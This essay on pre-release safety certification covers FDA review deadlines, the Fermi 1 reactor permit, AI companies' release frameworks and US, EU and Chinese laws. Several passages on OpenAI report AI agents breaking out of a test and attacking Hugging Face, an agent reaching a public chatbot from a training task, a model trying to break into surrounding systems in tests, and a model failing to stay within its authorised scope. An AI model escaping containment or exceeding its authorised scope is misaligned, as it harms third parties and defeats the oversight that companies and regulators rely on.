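The victims of a delay are much harder to identify. If a woman dies of a heart attack while a useful heart drug is waiting for approval, her family has no reason to connect her death with the FDA. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the agency, complained in 1974 that he could not find one congressional investigation into a failure to approve a drug, but that there had been too many hearings criticising approvals to count.

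The formula for the signer's risk threshold shows how large this bias could be. In an invented example, a drug brings patients a benefit of 100 but does 1,000 of damage if it is dangerous. Patients would want the regulator to approve it if the risk was below 10 per cent. If she takes the blame for all the damage but gets credit for only a tenth of the benefit, she will approve it only if the risk is below 1 per cent. She accepts too little risk even though she is honest and has no financial interest in the drug, whereas a chief executive with a bonus at stake would accept too much.

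The bias is weaker when people know what they are waiting for. In October 1988, AIDS activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments, and the agency could no longer assume that delays would go unnoticed. Companies also complain about delays, though they are concerned about their own losses as well as about patients.

### Approvals just before a deadline

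In 1992 Congress tried to speed up drug reviews with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide by fixed dates. Since a revision in 1997, it has had 10 months for a standard application and six for a priority one, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The additional staff presumably account for part of that drop.

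Critics said the fees would make the FDA too dependent on drug companies. The arrangement is better than the old one in Gujarat, since a company pays its fee whatever the FDA decides and cannot hire a more lenient regulator. But Congress must renew the fee programme every five years, and an agency that kept missing its review deadlines might struggle to defend the fees that pay its reviewers.

The FDA's drug review deadlines are milder than deemed approval, which some AI bills include and which grants approval automatically if the regulator is late. KFF Health News notes that no law requires the FDA to meet its deadlines, and a drug stays off the market if the agency misses one. The agency can also meet a deadline by refusing the drug. Even so, an official who still has questions in the last week before a deadline may find it easier to approve a drug than to write a refusal that the company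 will contest.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked for a link between review deadlines and later safety problems in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008). They used approval times for new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Once there were deadlines, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box", the FDA's most serious warning, and 3.3 times the odds that the manufacturer would stop selling at least one form of the drug. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimates were imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first figure ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

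FDA staff disputed the result in the same journal and said the data contained errors. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected the data and stood by their main finding, but the original figures warrant caution.

Drugs the FDA approved just before the deadline had more problems than those it approved afterward, even though the later approvals took longer to review. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so drugs approved near a deadline may have been riskier from the start. But if that were the whole explanation, the drugs approved after the deadline should have done at least as badly. The difference supports the idea that the deadline cut short some useful work, though reviewers may also have differed in which drugs they were willing to hold back.

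Later research mostly points the same way. In a 2012 article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. In a 2017 *JAMA* study of 222 treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that those approved close to a deadline had about 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems. Treatments approved in under 200 days had fewer problems than the rest, so speed by itself was probably not the cause. Some applications are easy enough to approve quickly and safely, but the deadline may not allow enough time to review harder ones.

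The deadlines may still have done more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the user-fee law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by bringing drugs to patients sooner, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 to unsafe drugs. The estimate depends on their assumptions about the value of each drug, but it suggests that a regulator who fears blame may need some pressure to decide.

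Suppose the regulator in the invented example would lose 40 through criticism and reduced funding if she missed a deadline, and could avoid this only by approving the drug. Her threshold would rise from 1 to 5 per cent, closer to the 10 per cent that patients want. But the deadline could also stop her from running the analysis that would have revealed a 30 per cent risk. More staff would reduce delay without preventing that analysis.

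### Advisers without a veto at Fermi 1

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company asked the US Atomic Energy Commission for permission to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The reactor, later named Enrico Fermi 1, was a fast breeder, a relatively new type that makes more fuel than it uses. A group of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed such proposals for the Commission. The Commission also had a duty to promote civilian nuclear power. In *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation, Mazuzan and Walker describe how the Commission kept trying to protect the public without holding back the industry's growth.

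The advisers reported in June 1956 that they did not yet have enough evidence that the reactor could run safely at that site. On 4 August the Commission issued a construction permit anyway, without a public hearing, as the law then allowed. It had not published the report, but one commissioner had told Congress about the advisers' doubts. Three trade unions, including the car workers' union, then asked the Commission to reconsider.

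The following year Congress established the advisory committee in law. It required the committee's reports on reactor applications to be public and the Commission to hold hearings. The committee's letter on a test reactor in Ohio, *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), shows that it was reporting under the amended Act by November 1957. The Commission could still overrule the committee, but the public would know when it did.

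After months of hearings, the Commission kept the Fermi permit in force. An appeals court set that decision aside in 1960, ruling that the Commission needed the same finding of safety before construction as before operation. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), holding that the Commission could proceed in two steps. To permit construction, it needed reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could operate at the site without undue risk. It could postpone a definitive finding about the finished design, but had to make one before the reactor ran.

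Justice Douglas, dissenting with Justice Black, thought that the safety finding had to come first. He warned that once a company had invested millions in a reactor, momentum would favor the company. The majority could answer that nobody can test the final design of a new kind of machine before it exists, and that the Commission had told the company from the start that its permit was provisional. Both points have some force. A preliminary certificate lets a developer gather evidence, but each certificate makes a later refusal more expensive.

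In October 1962, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards said in its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* that research since 1956, including experience with fast reactors in Britain and the Soviet Union, had removed its earlier reservations. The committee supported operating the plant at up to one megawatt of heat, compared with the 200 megawatts the company planned for later.

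On 5 October 1966, part of the core of the Enrico Fermi 1 reactor melted because a loose metal plate had blocked the flow of coolant to some of the fuel. The designers had added such plates late, as an extra safety measure. The operators shut the reactor down, nobody was hurt, and no dangerous amount of radiation escaped from the plant. By December 1969 the company was preparing to restart the reactor, according to the committee's *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969).

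The advisers had withdrawn their objections four years before the accident, and a veto in 1956 would probably have delayed the reactor without preventing the blocked coolant. The accident is therefore a weaker reason to criticize the Commission than the 1956 decision itself. The Commission gave a permit to a project it wanted, without evidence that its own experts considered sufficient, and the public learned of their doubts only because a commissioner disclosed them. Publishing those doubts would have corrected the secrecy but would not have stopped the permit, since the unions knew about them within weeks and still lost.

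### Conditions for independence

A certifier's independence depends on how it is appointed. If a company can choose among certifiers, each has an incentive to be known as lenient, even if the company never asks for a favour. Random assignment removes this incentive but requires enough qualified certifiers. Where a certifier must spend months learning how a client operates, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning it for several years. This would suit frontier AI better than a new assignment for every model, though long contact may also make the certifier sympathetic to the company.

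A certifier's pay should not depend on whether it grants certification, and should be high enough to cover a proper investigation. A levy on all AI developers could fund a central pool to pay certifiers. Developers might lobby to shrink the pool if refusals became common, so the legislature should fix the levy for several years.

Certifiers need access to evidence that the company did not choose to show them. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditors would visit, so they could have run their cleaning equipment on those days and switched it off afterwards. A developer could similarly give the certifier a more cautious version of a model than the one it plans to release. This would be riskier if certifiers could test the released version unannounced. It would also be riskier if they could interview staff and read internal test results, since the people most likely to know about a problem work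 for the company.

Competence may be the hardest condition to meet for AI. The repeat visits in Gujarat worked because two teams could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same standard method. If their readings differed widely, someone had probably been careless or dishonest. Two competent teams testing whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon might disagree for legitimate reasons, such as how they chose the novices or how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities. A bonus for matching the second team could then reward auditors for guessing its results. Until the tests are more standardised, checking that the certifier ran the tests it claims to have run and recorded the results accurately would be safer than paying it for agreement.

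A certifier also needs the power to refuse, or someone else who will act on its report. Gujarat's auditors could not close a plant, but the regulator could, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. The nuclear advisers, by contrast, reported to a Commission that wanted the reactor built. If an AI certifier can only advise, the law could require any official who overrules it to publish and answer its objection before the release. The official would still make the decision. A certifier with a veto should have to give reasons for a refusal, and the company should be able to appeal, because fear of blame can otherwise lead the certifier to refuse models that would do far more good than harm.

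The certifier needs enough time, and what happens when time runs out matters as much as the number of days. A deadline can require the certifier to sign, refuse, or state publicly which evidence is missing, with the release barred unless it signs. This still exposes an agency that is merely slow. If the company is responsible for the missing evidence, the deadline should be paused until the company supplies it. Otherwise, a developer could gain an advantage by sending its most worrying results in the last week.

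## Release decisions inside AI companies

Frontier AI companies mostly certify their own models. Their published frameworks assign the release decision to executives or internal committees, who may consult outside testers but don't need their approval. The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since version 3.0 (February 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025).

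| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, after advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety and compliance councils | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Evidence | A Risk Report on capabilities, threats and protections | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A safety case for each dangerous capability level the model reaches | Test results before and after safeguards, with a recommendation |
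| Standard of certainty | A reasoned judgement about overall risk | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Risk is at an acceptable level | Risk is low or medium, and the benefits outweigh it |
| Who can overrule | The board of directors | The board, which has a Safety and Security Committee | No named person or body | The board has general oversight but no stated veto |
| Who is told | The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (which elects some directors) and the public, with redactions | The board committee and the public | The public, and governments if a serious risk remains | The public, in summary |

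None of these standards includes a probability, so two chief executives could accept very different risks and both comply. The frameworks also set no penalty for a false statement.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, is more detailed about evidence. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it. It also records why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion, which gives staff something specific to check after the release. But deciding whether a model has reached a threshold is still a "holistic judgment".

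The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can delay a model's launch, but the launch goes ahead if the committee does nothing. When the company created the committee in 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Later that year OpenAI made the committee independent of management and gave it the authority to delay launches. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* describes it as the final filter before release, but release does not require its approval. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, and the committee oversees them.

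The committee can intervene only if it learns of a problem in time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial company, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He may therefore hear of a planned launch earlier. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge the company by results they could verify.

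The people who supply the evidence are less independent than the committee. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a July 2026 newsletter article, describes a reorganisation that put OpenAI's safety teams under a vice president who reports to the chief research officer. A safety team that wants to delay a model now has to persuade the executive whose department built it.

Google DeepMind's framework requires an approved safety case before "general availability", but a company can let the public use a model before then. In March 2025, under an earlier version of the framework, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" release. It published the model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google may well have completed its internal review on time, but in the meantime outsiders were using the model and could not check this.

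### How outsiders score the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies for the non-profit SaferAI. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The assessors scored each company on every criterion and gave quotations and reasons for each score.

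Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores are not only due to criteria that nobody could meet. The gap between best existing practice and the median company was widest in governance, at 75 per cent compared with 20 per cent.

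Several of the weaknesses concern how companies approve releases. In most frameworks, the assessors could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, though Anthropic scored 75 per cent. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment.

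These scores measure what companies wrote down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ, that they checked whether commitments existed more than how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. The benchmark also came partly from SaferAI's earlier work, so a low score can mean that a company manages risk in a different way. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent applies to a policy it has since replaced.

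The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published in summer 2025, graded seven companies on 33 indicators, some of which cover conduct that the frameworks don't. Anthropic again came first, with a C+, and no company received more than a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. Both organisations campaign for stricter safety practices, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between assessors with different views. Both publish their reasons, so a company can at least dispute individual scores.

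### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made an unusually clear promise to pause training or delay deployment whenever the company's models became too capable for the safety measures it had ready. Later versions had the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether models had reached that point.

The policy appears to have changed a release in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a biological weapon, so it released the model with the stronger filters and security that its policy required for that danger. Eight days earlier, the company had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal the model. The signer therefore had to meet a standard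 that the company could change shortly before the release.

That spring, OpenAI had also removed persuasion from the main dangers in its Preparedness Framework. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now deal with persuasion through usage rules or leave it to regulators. The Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no danger levels for it. Legal requirements may therefore have restored, in a weaker form, a category that the company had dropped voluntarily.

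Anthropic went much further in version 3.0 of its policy, giving up its general promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and considered the danger serious. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also promised to publish safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report explaining how its models' abilities, the likely threats and its protections fit together. When it releases a model between reports, it may rely on an older report, with an update in the documents it publishes at launch.

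Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to study the newest models. It also said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that some of the strongest security measures might be impossible for a single company, and that governments had not imposed them on everyone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

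Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he welcomed the reports but worried that, with fixed thresholds gone, danger could grow gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. The new condition about competitors is also weak, because in a close race no company has a significant lead, so none would have to stop, however dangerous the models became. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

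Anthropic is right that a unilateral pause might achieve little if a rival would release an equally dangerous model a month later, but the old promise mattered most in that situation. In the formula for the signer's risk threshold, a race raises the gain from releasing, and a commitment made beforehand is useful because it doesn't change with the gain. Without it, the chief executive makes each decision under whatever pressure exists at the time, though she may still decide to wait. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

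### What OpenAI's directors heard about GPT-4

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board before either company published a safety framework. The board was supposed to review and approve important models before release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested in India a version of its Bing search engine that used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed his account.

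The requirement failed because Microsoft already had the model and could release it to users without anyone's approval. Kokotajlo said that the safety board did nothing to stop the wider launch once it learned of the tests. A company that hosts its own model could prevent an unapproved launch by building its systems so that engineers cannot open access until the approver enters a code.

In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, Keach Hagey reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the company's safety board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and found approval for only one. Hagey also reports that Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, didn't need the safety board's review. The company's top lawyer told Murati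 he didn't know where Altman had got that impression.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Fortune (2025) attributes the dismissal to concerns about his leadership and communication with the directors, particularly about safety. Helen Toner, one of those directors, later said that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that an outside review had found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. The two accounts are partly compatible, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive's statements about safety without thinking that a product is dangerous. A published report might have settled more of the dispute, but the review produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation.

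If Hagey's account is right, the paperwork was useful even though the approval process was weak, because Toner could compare what Altman had said with a list of approvals. She could not have done this if the safety board had given its views only in conversation. She also had to ask, which a busier or more trusting director might not have done.

### Holding back Astra

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model in September 2026, are a better test of a written framework. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around the same time, a model for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and then restored limited access.

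On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework did not define those safeguards in advance, so OpenAI had to write the standard itself and would then certify that it had met it.

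OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. It also isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring, which increased the computing needed for the activity it covered by about 20 per cent. If the monitors flagged a probable breach of a critical boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

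OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests designed to get past its training, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. That left filters and monitoring to catch the requests Astra did not refuse. In further tests, which used traps based on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did.

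OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. The company initially restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. On 22 September it noted in Astra's system card, the safety document accompanying the release, that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions (OpenAI, 2026). Updating the tests was sensible, but the company had based the decision on tests it chose to revise within three weeks.

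OpenAI attributed the August interruption to the July attack and the evidence about Astra. The attack better explains the general pause in reinforcement learning, which covered more than one model. Some other measures closely followed OpenAI's decision on 7 August that Astra might be Critical under the framework. The company began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools and applied its strictest security to Astra and other cyber work. Public pressure affected the whole company during those weeks, so it does not easily explain why Astra received extra restrictions on the day of the rating. OpenAI might have restricted such a capable model without a framework, but the rating at least gave staff a definite point at which to do so.

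Employees were another source of pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior safety staff who had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, going ahead would have deprived OpenAI of people it needed to build its next model. In the formula, this loss lowers the gain from acting, whether or not anybody has to sign a safety certification.

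On 28 September, a few weeks after Astra's release, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI still cited the model as one it was holding back to meet its safety standards. This is stronger evidence of restraint than the August delay, because OpenAI stopped a planned launch over a test result.

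It is still hard to attribute the wait to the framework. OpenAI could sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so it lost less by waiting than a company with nothing else to offer. In July, it had also suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent reached a public chatbot from a training task, and another public accident soon afterward would have been more damaging than a first one. Both factors would have made a chief executive more cautious regardless of the rules.

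Legal exposure probably mattered less. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which is little compared with the revenue from a leading model. The voluntary White House Accord came a day after the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, so it cannot have been in force when OpenAI decided, though the company may have known it was coming. Civil claims after an accident could far exceed the fine, but OpenAI would have faced those even without a framework.

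A refusal would be stronger evidence for the framework if it came in a quiet year, when a rival was ahead and OpenAI had no similar product on sale. OpenAI has described the competitive disadvantage of its pause, and InfoCom reports that OpenAI made the decision without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. This suggests that competition did not outweigh the other pressures in September 2026, but the same executives might not refuse again once memories of the summer's accidents had faded.

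### A safety case before training continues

On the day of the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed an earlier sign-off, during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would amount to safety cases, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

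The proposal addresses the damage a model can do while the company is still training it, which a release decision comes too late to prevent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. OpenAI had taken a smaller step by requiring Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before more employees could use it (OpenAI).

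卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the procedure would work. The team responsible for a training run writes a case covering how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company isolates the model, and how it monitors the run. Another employee then writes a "dissent report", looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk separately. The training team must respond to the report.

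The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also be ready to pause every affected run if it discovers a problem, such as a new security flaw, that could invalidate the case. The board's safety committee can read the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them.

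This process is much closer to a certification requirement than OpenAI's release process is, because by default a training run does not start or continue. The dissent report would have been useful at Morton Thiokol, where the engineers' objections to launching Challenger never reached NASA's most senior officials. It would also have given someone the job of questioning whether the Nimrod aircraft was safe, which its safety case mostly assumed. A dissenter who wants a good relationship with the training team may still write a mild report, so it matters who chooses her and who decides whether she is promoted.

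If several reviewers each have a veto, the most cautious one decides. For example, if three reviewers would accept risks of up to 10, 20 and 30 per cent, the run stops if the risk is above 10 per cent. The protection is weaker if all three have the same information and the same interest in finishing the model, because their thresholds will then be close together. A chief executive could also replace a reviewer who refused too often. This would be harder to do quietly if every veto had to be sent to the board committee with its reasons, even if the reviewer later withdrew it.

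*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment in a given context. What the case covers is less certain during training than for a finished model, because the system is still changing and may acquire an ability that nobody considered when the reviewers approved the run. A safety case for a training run therefore has to rely more on isolation and monitoring, which the company can test beforehand, than on claims about how the model will behave. It also needs an expiry point, such as a set amount of further training, after which the team must make the case again.

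OpenAI said it was already applying the guidelines and expected to revise them, but it has been more cautious about outside approval. In September 2026 it proposed international technical standards that would not automatically require licences or reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Later that year, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit.

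InfoCom reports that a proposal to base limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, left open how to enforce the limits and what part governments would play. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements in reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

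## Laws and bills on sign-off for frontier AI

No American law in force in December 2026 requires anyone to certify that a frontier model is safe before its release. State laws make developers publish safety plans and reports, and the federal government relies mainly on voluntary schemes. The European Union and China come closer to requiring certification. In the European Union the company itself judges whether its model is safe, while in China a regulator has to accept the company's judgement.

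| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What someone must establish or do | Who | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model | The developer | The state can fine the developer, but nothing blocks the release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same | The developer | Much the same |
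| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | The developer and an outside auditor | Much the same |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is in force, and signing the code is optional | Judge that systemic risk is acceptable | The developer | A company that signed the code must not proceed |
| China's rules on generative AI | In force | Pass a security assessment and file it | The developer, then the internet regulator | The service stays closed to the public |
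| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Give the government up to 30 days' access | The developer | The release goes ahead |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Check that safety controls work | An internal team and an outside auditor | The release goes ahead |

### What the states require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model no later than the day of release. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, but the law does not set a required result, so a report with alarming findings would still comply.

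The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its own framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. This standard is stricter than one that penalizes only knowing falsehoods, because an executive who avoided an obvious test would struggle to show that her reassurance was reasonable.

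The framework itself is easier to change. A federal draft gives developers 30 days to publish any important change to a framework, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the state laws closely match the draft. A company could therefore loosen a rule the day before a release and publish its reasons a month later. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, and a company could do the same under SB 53 without breaking the law if it published the change on time.

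SB 53 covers internal deployment only through a reporting requirement. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but the office cannot stop that use.

The New York legislature originally passed a stronger rule in its 2025 RAISE Act, which prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after agreeing on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

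Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which may catch a company that publishes a good framework and ignores it, but are less useful if the framework is weak. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this criticism of similar audits in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. Under that proposal, the auditor would test the company against its own framework and would not check whether its public reports were complete.

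California has also begun to regulate the auditors, enacting a process for validating them in October 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares this process with the outside audits in the federal accord. SB 813, which is part of California's effort, would have gone further as introduced in 2025. It would have let private organisations certify models and given the developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Certification would have stayed optional, but developers would have had a financial reason to seek it and to look for a lenient certifier.

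### The perjury clause California dropped

California came close to a true certification requirement in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its early text exempted developers from most of the bill's duties if they determined, before training, that they could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, and certified this to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. Developers without the exemption had to certify each year, also under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the bill.

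Perjury is a felony in California, punishable by up to four years in prison. Investors and start-up founders objected that a developer could go to prison for failing to predict how somebody would misuse a model. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake would not be a crime. He nevertheless replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones in August 2024. His office said that opponents had misrepresented the clause and that a civil penalty would deter lying well enough.

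Wiener was right about the law, but his opponents had some reason to worry. The exemption required a prediction about a model that did not exist yet. If the prediction proved wrong, a prosecutor could search the company's internal messages for anyone who had expressed doubts, so a cautious lawyer might advise staff not to express any. The clause would also have been hard to use. Prosecutors have convicted few chief executives for false certificates about company accounts, which are much easier to check than a forecast of what a model will be able to do. California probably lost only a modest deterrent by dropping the clause.

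The same amendments changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" and dropped the planned agency. The final bill still prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. It also required a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Scott Wiener's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating models by size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which sets no conditions on releasing a model. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation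 In The New Congress* (2026) reports that he now proposes independently verified safety standards, with fines for companies that violate them.

### Europe and China

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

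A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how a company can meet these duties. A company that signs it must define in advance what level of systemic risk it will accept, then determine whether each model's risks are within that level. If they are not, it must reduce them to that level before proceeding with development, release or use. The company also sends the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies its conclusion and describes what would make the justification fail.

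This is a form of self-certification in which a company may not proceed unless it judges that it has met criteria it wrote itself. The penalty is larger than any in American state law. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine one that refuses. A company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for each violation of SB 53.

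OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta declined, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign avoids the code's explicit promise not to proceed, but it must still manage systemic risk and persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate.

China regulates public services more than models. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before opening the service to the public. Officials call this a filing, but in practice it works as an approval because they may test the service themselves and can refuse to register it.

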